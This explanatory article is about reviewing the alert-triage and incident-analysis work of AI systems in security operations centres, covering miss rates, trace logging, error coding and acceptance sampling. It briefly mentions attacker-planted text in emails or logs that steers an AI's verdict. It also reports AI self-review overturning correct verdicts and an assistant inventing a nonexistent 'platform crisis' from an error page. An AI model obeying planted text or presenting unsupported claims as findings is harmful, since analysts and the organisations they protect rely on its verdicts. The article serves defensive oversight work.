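# Reviewing AI outputs and AI-linked incidents in security operations

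## What AI systems do in security operations and why their errors are hard to see

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for attacks and responds to them. Its detection tools raise an alert whenever activity matches a suspicious pattern, such as a login from an unusual country or an email that an employee reports as fraudulent. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but someone still has to triage each one, which means deciding whether to close it or escalate it to an analyst for further work. Junior analysts used to do this. Many SOCs now give some or all of the job to AI systems built on large language models, and some let the system act on its conclusions, for example by locking an account.

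These systems make mistakes, so a team that relies on them needs a routine for checking their work and for tracing the security incidents that a wrong output helped cause. The most harmful mistakes are the ones analysts are least likely to come across in their daily work.

### The path of an alert

According to *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026), every SOC collects data, detects threats in it, triages the alerts, investigates the ones that matter and responds to real threats. AI is changing all five stages, but it most clearly takes over a decision in triage.

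Microsoft documents one such product, a triage agent for its Defender security suite, in enough detail to follow a single alert. When an employee reports a suspicious email in Outlook, the report creates an alert. The agent starts automatically, assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident (the case file that holds the alert) so that analysts can find it later. It then examines the evidence. If it judges the email harmless, it resolves the alert, and no person has to open it. If it judges the email malicious, the incident stays open for an analyst. In both cases the agent writes out its reasons and draws a diagram of the steps it took. An analyst who disagrees can change the classification and, for email alerts only, can also have the agent learn from the correction.

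When the agent judges an alert in Defender harmless, it labels the alert a "False Positive", meaning that the detection tool raised it unnecessarily. Real attacks that the agent closes by mistake get the same label as correct closures, so the number of "False Positive" labels is a count of closures, not of the AI's errors.

Harder alerts need an investigation, for which the AI also writes database queries. To judge a strange login, it searches the logs for the account's other logins, the addresses they came from and what the account did next. A query with the wrong account name or time window returns nothing, which looks the same as a clean record. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an opinion piece promoting the vendor Exaforce, describes a successful investigation. A customer saw suspicious activity on one of its machine accounts (accounts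 that software uses, here in Amazon's cloud). Exaforce's system traced the activity to a residential internet address, which belonged to a shared employee workspace, and the team could quickly confirm the harmless explanation. The verdict depended entirely on the link between the address and the workspace, and a wrong link would have produced an equally fluent explanation.

After a verdict, the AI may write the summary and the incident report, and sometimes carry out the response. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) surveyed 536 practitioners for SANS, a security training and research organisation. Of those who answered, 47% used AI for investigating incidents, 39% for automated incident response and 35% for summarising security issues, while 40% used generative AI to write incident reports. Organisations vary widely in how freely they let AI act. The security startup Strike48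 polled 534 security and IT leaders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, 47% keep people executing or pre-approving every action, 23% let agents act within set boundaries, and 30% allow high or full autonomy.

### How many teams use AI

Estimates of AI use for 2026 range from 25% to 79%, probably because the surveys asked about different things. The highest figure comes from *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), which surveyed 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations. It found that 79% use AI or machine learning tools, a wording broad enough to include much older statistical software. Only 36% of respondents have made the tools a defined part of SOC operations, while the other 43% use them outside any defined workflow. Bromiley's survey found that 78% actively use AI in security strategy, up from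 50% in 2025. Among those users, just 27% call their deployment mature and 7% call it fully autonomous.

Surveys that asked about deployment mostly give lower numbers, and vendors paid for nearly all of them:

- Strike48 found that 74% had deployed AI agents in the SOC, against 36% in May. A doubling within months is hard to credit without knowing whether the two samples match.
- TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) gives 57% of organisations that have a SOC. The figure appears to come from a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners, which the vendor Crogl commissioned, as BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) relates.
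- Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* has 40% deployed and 56% evaluating or piloting. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) puts that sample at 250.
- Dropzone AI found 39% in full production, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*.
- Flashpoint found that only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI, as Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports.

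The SANS surveys also involve commercial interests. SANS Institute (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and twelve other companies as sponsors of the AI survey, and Bromiley works at Prophet Security, which sells AI triage. Still, it seems safe to conclude that most SOCs use some AI and that far fewer have built it into a process anyone could review. Bromiley found 39% of organisations using generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy. An analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot and acts on the answer may leave no record to check.

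### Four outcomes and three rates

A triage decision can end in four ways:

| | AI closes the alert | AI escalates the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **The activity is an attack** | Missed attack (false negative) | Caught attack (true positive) |
| **The activity is harmless** | Correct closure (true negative) | False alarm (false positive) |

Three rates follow from counting them.

- Miss rate = missed attacks ÷ (missed attacks + caught attacks)
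- Closure accuracy = correct closures ÷ (correct closures + missed attacks)
- Share sent to analysts = (caught attacks + false alarms) ÷ all alerts

The miss rate and closure accuracy are easy to confuse because both involve missed attacks. The miss rate is the share of attacks that the system closed. Closure accuracy, which statisticians call negative predictive value, is the share of closed alerts that were correctly closed. When attacks are rare, a system can have high closure accuracy and still miss most of them.

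Suppose that 100,000 alerts arrive in some period and 100 of them are attacks. The AI system closes 40 of the attacks and nearly all of the harmless alerts. (The 40 is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, not a measurement of any product.)

| | Closed | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmless | 98,900 | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Total | 98,940 | 1,060 | 100,000 |

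Analysts receive only 1.06% of the alerts, which saves them a lot of work. Closure accuracy is 98,900 ÷ 98,940, or about 99.96%. The miss rate is 40 ÷ 100, or 40%. These figures all describe the same system in the same period, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.96%.

Closure accuracy barely changes with how well the system catches attacks, because it mostly reflects how rare attacks are (the base rate). A system that closed every alert without examining it would miss all 100 attacks and still score 99.90%. Cutting missed attacks from 40 to 10 would raise the score only from 99.96% to 99.99%. Closure accuracy is also a poor way to compare organisations. If 1,000 of the 100,000 alerts were attacks and the system still missed 40% of them, its score would fall to about 99.59%, even though it was no worse at detecting attacks.

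Missed attacks are harder to notice than false alarms. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, but the analyst looks into the case, finds nothing wrong and can correct the error. When the AI misses an attack, the case is closed and usually nobody looks at it again. In the example, only one in about 2,470 closed cases hides an attack, so an analyst who occasionally checked closed cases could go months without finding one.

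The same analysts would see 1,000 false alarms, conclude that the system escalates too readily, and ask for it to escalate less, which is liable to raise the miss rate. Bromiley's results suggest that this pressure to reduce false alarms exists in practice. When asked how they measure the success of AI, 41% of practitioners named fewer false-positive alerts and 45% named savings in time and cost, while only 25% track recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught (100% minus the miss rate). In addition, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, and about two-thirds said that AI guidance had misled them at least once in a year, but those answers can cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

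### Attacks that never reach the AI

The miss rate counts only attacks whose alerts the AI system judged. It leaves out attacks that raise no alert, which can happen when no detection rule covers the technique, when the attacker logs in with a valid account and behaves like its owner, or when the team has switched the rule off. According to Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), up to 40% of organisations in Prophet Security's survey had disabled specific detection rules because they lacked the capacity to deal with the results. An automatic tuning rule may also resolve an alert before the AI system judges it. Microsoft's agent skips such alerts, and Microsoft tells customers to disable the tuning rules for alerts that they want the agent to triage.

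Some alerts are never investigated by either a person or a machine. Prophet Security puts them at 28% of the total, Dropzone AI at 55%, and the Ponemon study at 63%. All three figures come from companies that sell a remedy, and they differ too much to rely on any one of them. But the problem is real. About 60% of Prophet Security's respondents said that an alert they had missed or never investigated later proved material.

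Suppose that, besides the 100 attacks in the example, another 50 raised no alert. The organisation would have missed 90 of 150 attacks, or 60%, while the miss rate of its AI triage stayed at 40%. Reviewing every closed alert would uncover the 40 attacks that the triage missed, but none of the 50 that raised no alert.

Those 50 have to be found some other way. In Crowley's survey, 77% of respondents said that reports from users trigger a response from their SOC, and 63% said the same of threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders without waiting for an alert. Attacks can be discovered late. ITPro's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* covers a report by the vendor ExtraHop, in which 49% of organisations had identified ransomware only once the attackers were stealing data or had gone further. When an attack is discovered without an alert from the AI, the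 team should check whether there had been an alert and what happened to it. An alert that the AI closed points to a fault in triage, while the lack of one points to a gap in detection that retraining the triage system will not fix.

### Testing before purchase and review in use

The analyst firm Gartner predicts that by 2028 some 70% of large SOCs will pilot AI agents, but that only 15% will achieve measurable improvements without structured evaluation. Help Net Security's article on the forecast summarises Gartner's questions for buyers testing a triage product: whether it reduces the team's workload, which outcomes it improves, whether the vendor will survive, and whether its benchmarks come from a trial or from sustained production.

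However well a buyer tests an AI system before purchase, the results soon go out of date. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, explains why. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. AI systems can give different outputs for identical inputs. Vendors release new versions, and the data in live use drifts away from the test data. A trial can also use cases with known answers, whereas in live work the correct answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", a phrase the paper quotes. Security leaders seem to understand this. When Strike48 asked what they would need before trusting an agent with autonomy, the most common answer, at 57%, was proven accuracy in their own environment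 over time, which no purchase test can provide.

Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216 people, although the paper gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The categories apply to AI systems of every kind, and the last column shows what each one means in a SOC.

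| Category | Question | What could go wrong in alert triage |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The miss rate rises after a model update |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | The agent's login expires and alerts pile up |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and its output good? | Analysts approve summaries without opening the evidence |
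| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Text planted in an email steers the verdict |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Stored investigations hold personal data for too long |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Many organisations share one model's blind spots |

The document's main finding on methods is that practitioners lack trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring. Workshop participants were often unsure what to monitor and how, or what to do once they found an anomaly. How often to monitor and how to divide the checking between people and automated tools remain open questions. This is evidence of what practitioners find hard. No monitoring method was tested, and nothing in the document is specific to SOCs.

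SOCs have started validating their AI without waiting for guidance. In Bromiley's survey, 52% use periodic reviews, 49% use post-mortems after incidents, and 41% run the AI in parallel with traditional systems. Post-mortems begin only after someone has noticed an incident, so they cannot by themselves reveal attacks that go undetected.

In a full review cycle, the team stores every verdict with its investigation trace, which records what the AI searched for, what the searches returned and how the AI reached its conclusion. At set intervals, the team samples these cases, including closed alerts, and has people or other AI systems judge them again. It records each error and its cause, adds findings from real incidents, corrects the system and checks that the correction worked. It then schedules the next review.

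## Recording errors and finding their causes

A reviewer can tell whether the AI was right to close an alert by reinvestigating it from scratch. To find out why the AI was wrong, the reviewer also needs the AI's investigation trace, which the SOC must have stored at the time. Putting the alert through the AI again won't recover that trace. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a test of language models on security investigations, ran each task three times on two of the models with the randomness setting at zero. The models still used different commands on similar questions, and one wrong command could change the final answer. The vendor later retired one of the two models, which ruled out further runs.

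### What to store with each verdict

For each output, the SOC should store:

- the alert exactly as the AI received it
- the version of the model and of the prompt (the standing instructions that the SOC or vendor gives the model)
- every query in order, with its search terms, time window and result
- the verdict, the reasons and any confidence figure that the AI stated
- any action that followed, such as locking an account, and who approved it

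The trace must also distinguish a failed query from a query that found nothing. The SOC learns nothing about an account if a search for its logins times out, but a search that runs properly and returns no logins is evidence about that account name and time window only. If software stores both results as an empty list, neither the AI nor a later reviewer can tell them apart. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a triage system that labels each search by whether it returned records, ran and found nothing, or did not complete.

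It would make sense to add a label for results that the software cut short. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes a query that returned only the top ten values in each field. The attackers controlled their infected machines from at least eleven addresses, and the query left out the eleventh without warning.

A model can also mistake an error message for evidence. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 incidents in a personal assistant that runs on language models. In one of them, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the assistant expected content. The model turned the page into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the user received it as a routine digest. No automated check raised an alarm. A SOC's triage system could make the same mistake with the error text from a broken log search.

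### The review record

The trace covers what the AI did, and the reviewer's judgment goes into a separate review record. *AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a document published online for SOCs that use AI agents, offers a template for this record. The template has fields for the AI's decision and the analyst's correction, but not for the model version, the prompt version or the queries. The guidelines report no results from using the procedure they describe.

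The table fills in the template for an invented missed attack and adds the fields the template lacks. An alert flagged a login to a payroll clerk's account from an unfamiliar country. The AI searched for other activity under the wrong form of the account name, found none and closed the alert.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewed item | Alert A-20417 |
| AI decision or action | Closed as a false positive, no action on the account |
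| AI confidence | 0.90 |
| AI decision correct? | No |
| Corrected outcome | Reopened as a true positive, high severity |
| Reason for override | AI missed critical context |
| Confidence of correction | High |
| Missing context | Six minutes after the login, someone set the mailbox to forward invoices to an outside address |
| Analyst and review time | R. Lind, 14 May, 10:20 |
| Suggested improvement | Search by full email address |
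| *Added:* model and prompt version | Triage model 2.1, prompt 14 |
| *Added:* decisive query | "dosei", 24 hours: ran, 0 records. "d.osei@example.com", same window: 31 records |
| *Added:* symptom | Missed attack |
| *Added:* cause | Poor search (wrong form of account name) |
| *Added:* time closed, and who found the error | 2 May, 02:31; found by a reviewer sampling closed alerts |

The last row follows Wu's recommendation that an incident report state how long a fault went unnoticed and who noticed it. In Wu's system, faults went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and people reading the output found roughly 70% of them. Wu counted only faults that had got past the automated checks, so the 70% figure doesn't describe AI errors in general.

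Under the guidelines, analysts are asked to fill in the form when they find a discrepancy. A SOC should record every review, including those that confirm the AI's decision, because it needs to know how many cases it checked to calculate an error rate.

### From symptom to cause

The guidelines suggest "AI missed critical context" as an override reason. It fits the invented case, but it doesn't help anyone fix the problem, since the context was already in the logs. Another suggested reason, "Incorrect FP assessment by AI", only restates that the verdict was wrong.

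*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* shows why symptoms and causes need separate fields. The test put 229 questions from 25 security incidents to eleven models. A model could visibly fail by giving a wrong answer, giving up, or running out of turns. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions and answered 19.2% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on only 0.44% and answered 14.94% wrongly. Yet the most common cause of failure for both models was having failed an earlier question that the later one depended on. Neither model is recent, so the rates themselves are out of date. The cause to record is therefore the earliest step that went wrong. If an AI system looks up the wrong account and then runs five sensible queries on it, the only fault the SOC has to fix is the wrong lookup.

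Most causes become clear if the reviewer follows the decisive piece of evidence from the logs to the verdict.

| Cause | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| Missing data | The logs do not contain the decisive record |
| Poor search | The record is in the logs, but no query returned it |
| Misread evidence | A query returned the record, and the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it |
| Missing local context | The evidence fits both an attack and normal work, and only someone who knows the organisation can tell which |
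| Unsupported statement | The AI's reasons include a claim that matches nothing in the trace |
| Planted text | The evidence contains wording that an attacker wrote to influence the AI |

*SherAgent* (2026), a study of attack investigation, reports that records disappear when collection software filters or merges bulky file logs, and that attackers erase others. Missing records can also help identify a cause. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which tested AI agents on faults in cloud software, found that the agents sometimes ignored the absence of logs from a failed component, even though it pointed to the fault. A SOC has the same problem when a compromised machine stops sending logs.

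A miss caused by a poor search needs a different remedy from one caused by misread evidence. In one scenario in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, giving Claude seven log excerpts instead of three raised the share of known indicators it found from 50% to 100%. In another, GPT-4 had the right excerpt but named a machine's account when asked for a person's. Adding a few words to the question to rule out machine accounts fixed the error, whereas adding more excerpts presumably would not have.

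Some apparent misreadings happen because the AI lacks local knowledge. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) examined 19 false alarms that at least four models raised. GPT-5 mini, for example, took file names such as "popup_keys_64bit.bat" as a sign of software that steals passwords or records keystrokes. The researchers concluded that four of the 19 would be hard to label with certainty without outside information. An analyst who knows the answer to such a case should record what the AI would have needed to know, since a more capable model with the same evidence might make the same mistake.

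The invented platform crisis in Wu's study is an unsupported statement, and it shows that one error can have several causes. For each incident, Wu recorded what set it off, what spread it and what hid it. In the payroll example, the wrong account name set off the error, the AI's tendency to close alerts after an empty search turned it into a missed attack, and the lack of routine checks on closed alerts hid it for twelve days. If only the account name were corrected, the AI would still tend to close alerts after an empty search.

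Planted text needs separate treatment because an attacker can repeat it at will. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) warns that anyone able to write to a monitored log could insert text aimed at the model that reads it, but the warning is general and includes no measured rate. When reviewers find planted text, they should copy it into the record and search other closed alerts for it.

### Coding, counting and choosing what to fix

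Coding here means assigning each error to a category. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) start with open-ended notes on individual traces before sorting the notes into types of failure. In *Error analysis*, the software vendor Langfuse teaches the same method in five steps: collect traces, write notes, group them, count the groups and act. Husain (2026) warns in *Automating Error Analysis* against writing a list of criteria before looking at any data.

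The six causes above are such a list, so reviewers should write down what happened in their own words before choosing a cause, and should have "other" as an option. Wu split a category or created a new one whenever two incidents in a row failed to fit. Wu first sorted faults by the job or file in which they occurred, but gave that up because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated places. A SOC that files an error under "login alerts" may fix the account-name search there and leave it broken for email alerts. Wu and an AI assistant did all the sorting, with no independent check. A SOC can easily do better by having two people code some of the same cases separately and discuss any they code differently.

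Suppose that reviewers have coded 40 errors from one month (the figures are invented):

| Cause | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Poor search | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Misread evidence | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Missing local context | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Unsupported statement | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Planted text | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Missing local context caused the most errors but no missed attacks, while poor searches caused half of the missed attacks. If one missed attack counts as much as *w* false alarms, poor search scores 5*w* + 3 and missing local context scores 14. The team would therefore start with poor search if *w* exceeds 2.2, and few SOCs would set it lower than that. A formal scheme would use severity classes with a tolerance for each. The single case of planted text also deserves early attention, whatever its score.

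The two columns can't be added together as a single count, because the ten missed attacks are only the ones a review happened to find.

### What 6,235 traces show about missed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to a large set of traces. They built a test called ALERT-BENCH by replaying four days of recorded logs, including a staged attack, through Wazuh, an open-source system for storing and searching security logs. The AI received one alert at a time, chose which log searches to run, and then closed or escalated the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack and 1,022 were harmless. The researchers compared five common ways of organising an AI investigation, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

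| Approach | Method | Maximum searches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in the light of the last result | 5 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 15 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 10 |

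All five approaches missed at least 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts. Direct-Prompt, the simplest and cheapest to run, missed the fewest, at 91. Self-Consistency missed 54.2% and CoVe 70.2%, though CoVe processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt. Different approaches tended to miss different attacks, and only 26 were missed by all five. The evidence was therefore sufficient in most cases, and the outcome depended on how the AI investigated.

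Empty searches account for many of the misses. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when no search returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that had retrieved nothing. Another 937 closures after empty searches were correct, so attacks made up 18.4% of the alerts that the AI closed in this way, compared with 18.0% of the whole sample. An alert closed after empty searches was thus about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random, so the investigation had not helped the SOC judge whether it was one.

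This is a correlation, and the attacks that left few traces may have been harder to recognise anyway. Reviewers can still use it to find suspect closures with little effort, because software can count the searches that returned records. Checking every closure with a count of zero would have meant reviewing 1,148 of the 6,235 investigations and would have covered 35% of the missed attacks. It would not have covered the other 65%, which came from investigations where at least one search returned records.

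Having the AI check its own verdicts made them less accurate. In Self-Refine and CoVe, the review took place in the same context, so the model reread its own earlier reasoning along with the evidence. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but turned 79 correct ones into errors. It made the system more likely to report an attack, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. CoVe's review corrected 25 verdicts and turned 132 correct ones into errors, but it made the system less likely to report an attack, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. Self-Refine changed 74 of its 95 verdicts without any new record. A SOC that buys a product with "self-verification" shouldn't count that feature as a review.

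The AI also ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, even though a closure usually ends the matter. The averages differed by at most 25%. Four of the five approaches found less before closing alerts than before escalating them. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation. Part of this gap may be because harmless alerts have fewer related records to find.

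### The redesign and its limits

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a new system, AIDA, around these findings. One AI agent, the Strategist, investigates and commits to a verdict. A second, the Adversary, sees the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third, the Judge, weighs both sides and either decides or asks for another round of searching. The Judge can close an alert only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless or after an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it, so a search that finds nothing isn't enough.

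On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attacks, a miss rate of 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the original approaches, and its closure accuracy was 99.3%. It averaged 4.79 searches before a closure and 2.27 before an escalation. Each alert cost about 11 cents.

The debate between agents does not seem to be the reason AIDA caught more attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time to withdraw a false alarm. It never corrected a missed attack, so the Strategist must already have caught every attack that AIDA escalated. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, as many as the full system, with less than a fifth of the text. The Strategist's instructions may explain much of this. Tsegai and colleagues told it to treat closing an alert as the riskier decision and to try other searches when the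 first ones found nothing. A fair comparison would give the original five approaches the same instructions.

There are also reasons to doubt that AIDA's miss rate in a working SOC would be close to 3.1%. The researchers tested AIDA on the alerts whose failures had inspired it, after tuning its instructions on 170 others from the same four days. The test alerts had little variety, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of a web server for hidden pages and weaknesses. Two detection rules for rejected web requests also account for 220 of the attack alerts, and neither rule produced a harmless alert. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed 5 attacks and raised no false alarms, while AIDA missed 7 and raised 12. Designing that filter would have required hindsight, but a test on which such a crude filter does better than AIDA is weak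 evidence of how AIDA would handle harder cases. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from web scanning.

A second replay from the same family of recordings was somewhat reassuring. It had 337 alerts and a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft, and AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts. AIDA missed the other because of another poor search. The Strategist looked for a web path that appeared only once in the scan and found only the original alert, and all three agents accepted the result. Twenty attacks are too few to establish a miss rate, and results also varied greatly with the underlying model. On the 300 alerts, a small Qwen model matched GPT-4.1, while the smallest Llama model caught only 9.3% of the attacks. None of these tests took place in a working SOC.

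### Errors in ratings and reports

A triage verdict is either right or wrong, but when AI rates the urgency of a software vulnerability, it can be wrong by one or more levels, so the record needs the size and direction of the error. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested AI on this task with a US government scheme that has four levels: Track, Track*, Attend and Act. They counted ratings above the correct level as false positives, because these waste effort on minor flaws, and ratings below it as false negatives, because dangerous flaws may go unrepaired. A reviewer can record the error as a signed number, so that rating a Track case as Attend is +2 and rating an Act case as Track is −3.

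To measure agreement with the correct ratings, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two sets of ratings agree on 60% of cases and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 0.20. Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, while weighted kappa penalises an error more the further it is from the correct level. Confusing Act with Attend therefore lowers weighted kappa less than confusing Act with Track.

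The study tested four models on 384 real vulnerabilities, using twelve prompt styles and three imaginary organisations, with three runs of each combination, or 165,888 queries in all. For the high-risk organisation, unweighted kappa was between 0.06 and 0.10, barely better than chance. Only DeepSeek R1 reached "fair" agreement on weighted kappa. All four models rated vulnerabilities too high more often than too low. They did worst at judging a flaw's potential harm to the organisation's mission or to people's wellbeing, where the best score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.79 for judging whether attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Missing local context is the likely cause, though the researchers had to make up the organisations because the official data had no correct answers for that question. The models were mostly cheap ones from 2024, so newer models may well do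 better. The bias towards high ratings is still worth checking for, because an overall accuracy figure would hide it.

A report can fail even if every statement in it is true. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) reviewed 13 public guidelines, interviewed 15 practitioners about what makes a good SOC report, and drew eleven criteria from the interviews. For example, a report should reach a clear conclusion, prioritize the next steps, explain what the affected machine is for, and show how the evidence supports the conclusion clearly enough for someone else to follow. Practitioners complained about reports that only listed the addresses involved, because the reader then had to investigate again.

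Many of these faults are omissions, which a reviewer can easily overlook because there is no faulty sentence to mark. Okada and colleagues therefore turned the criteria into a checklist, which they also had AI systems apply. A practitioner and one of the researchers separately tried it on ten real reports, then revised the wording where they had differed. After that revision, they agreed on whether a report satisfied an item for just over 60% of the items. With agreement that low, a change of reviewer could look like a change in report quality.

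Automatic scores that compare an AI report with a human one word by word cannot replace the checklist. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes a file upload failure caused by a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. The AI blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. Its report still scored well because it shared phrases such as "file upload" and "users" with the correct report.

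## Drawing a review sample and deciding whether a batch passes

A SOC can't fill in a review record for every alert its AI handles. In *AI Analyses in the SOC*, written for the Swiss security company InfoGuard, Bortoluzzi (2026) points out that analysts who recheck every AI result lose most of the time the AI was supposed to save. He also warns that a team that has seen a hundred correct results may approve the next one unread. A team can avoid both problems by reviewing a random sample, provided it decides in advance how many cases to review and how many errors it will tolerate.

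Factories have long used acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a few items from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. The best-known rules began as a US military standard, MIL-STD 105, and *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) traces today's international standard back to it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition in January 2026. The standard covers data, records and administrative procedures as well as physical products, so a SOC can apply it to closed alerts and their investigation traces.

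### The procedure

1. **Form a lot.** The final draft of the new edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), defines a lot as an amount of product, material or service that came about "under essentially the same conditions". It assumes one producer and one process. The AI's closures therefore belong in a different lot from those of human analysts, and if the vendor replaces the model on Wednesday, Tuesday's closures belong in a different lot from Thursday's.
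2. **Fix two numbers.** NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* describes a plan by the sample size *n* and the largest number of defective items, *c*, with which the lot still passes. The team has to choose both before it looks at any case, or it can keep adding cases until the result looks good.
3. **Draw the sample at random.** Every item needs the same chance of selection. If reviewers took the first 20 alerts of the morning, they would miss a fault that lasted from midnight to four.
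4. **Inspect each item with a check sheet.** This is a fixed list of questions that every reviewer answers for every case. An item with several faults still counts as one defective item.
5. **Decide.** The lot passes if the sample contains *c* or fewer defective items, and fails otherwise.

The strictness of a plan depends on *n* and *c* together. If a share *p* of the items in the lot is defective, the probability that the lot passes is

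P(pass) = Σ (from k = 0 to c) C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*, and each term of the sum is the probability that the sample contains exactly *k* defective items. For a sample of 20, a limit of 2 and a lot in which 10% of the alerts are defective, the probability of finding no defective alerts is 0.122, one is 0.270 and two is 0.285. These add up to 0.677, so the lot passes about 68% of the time. The spreadsheet formula BINOM.DIST(2, 20, 0.1, TRUE) gives the same answer.

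The formula treats each draw as independent, which is slightly wrong because reviewers don't put a case back after drawing it. For 20 alerts out of 500, an exact calculation still gives 68%. Clusters of errors in the batch don't change the result, as long as the draw is random.

A plan's operating characteristic curve plots the pass probability against *p*. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) drops the curves that earlier editions printed for every plan and explains how users can construct their own. A SOC should construct the curve before it adopts a plan, because plans that look alike can differ greatly in what they let through.

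### Expel's daily inspections

*How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) explains how Expel, a company that monitors other organisations' systems for attacks, used acceptance sampling in its SOC when human analysts still judged the alerts. On a typical day, Expel's detection software reduced millions of events to about 500 alerts for analysts. About 33 of those led to a deeper investigation, and two or three turned out to be security incidents. Expel treated each type of work as a separate daily lot.

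| Lot | Daily size | Sample size | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | About 500 | 20 | 4 |
| Investigations | 30 | 5 | 4 |
| Incidents | 2–3 | 3 | 4 |

Peters and Hencinski call these numbers made up, though the process is real. They also show an actual day, 5 May 2021, which was busier: 672 alerts, 67 investigations and one incident. The difference affects the sample size. QCADVISOR's *Single Sampling Plan for Normal Inspection (ISO 2859-1)* (2023) reproduces the standard's tables, which offer three general inspection levels. At level I, the lightest and the one Expel used, a lot of 281 to 500 needs a sample of 20, while a lot of 501 to 1,200 needs 32. A SOC that handles roughly 500 alerts a day would switch between these sample sizes every few days, and the simplest remedy is to review 32 every day.

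To run an inspection, a team member opened a small program and chose a day. The program drew random samples from both the day and night shifts and showed the check sheet for each type of work. The incident sheet asked, for example, whether the analyst had taken the right action and listed the right repairs. Peters and Hencinski wanted the checks to give the same result whoever applied them, because otherwise a shift with lenient graders would look better than the rest. Inspectors corrected and recorded each defect they found, and tracked defect counts by type of work.

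Expel's inspectors noticed that analysts investigated alerts from Amazon's cloud in different ways, so the company automated the steps. The inspectors also found many defects in the findings that analysts typed for the two most common kinds of incident, so Expel automated those reports too. Peters and Hencinski say that quality went up, but they give no before-and-after figures for either change.

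### Four defects or four per cent

Peters and Hencinski describe their limit for alerts as no more than four defects. If the same limit applied literally to incidents and investigations, the incident inspection would be pointless, because a sample of three can't contain more than four defective items. The investigation lot would fail only if all five sampled cases were defective, which would happen on about 3% of days even if half of Expel's investigations were defective.

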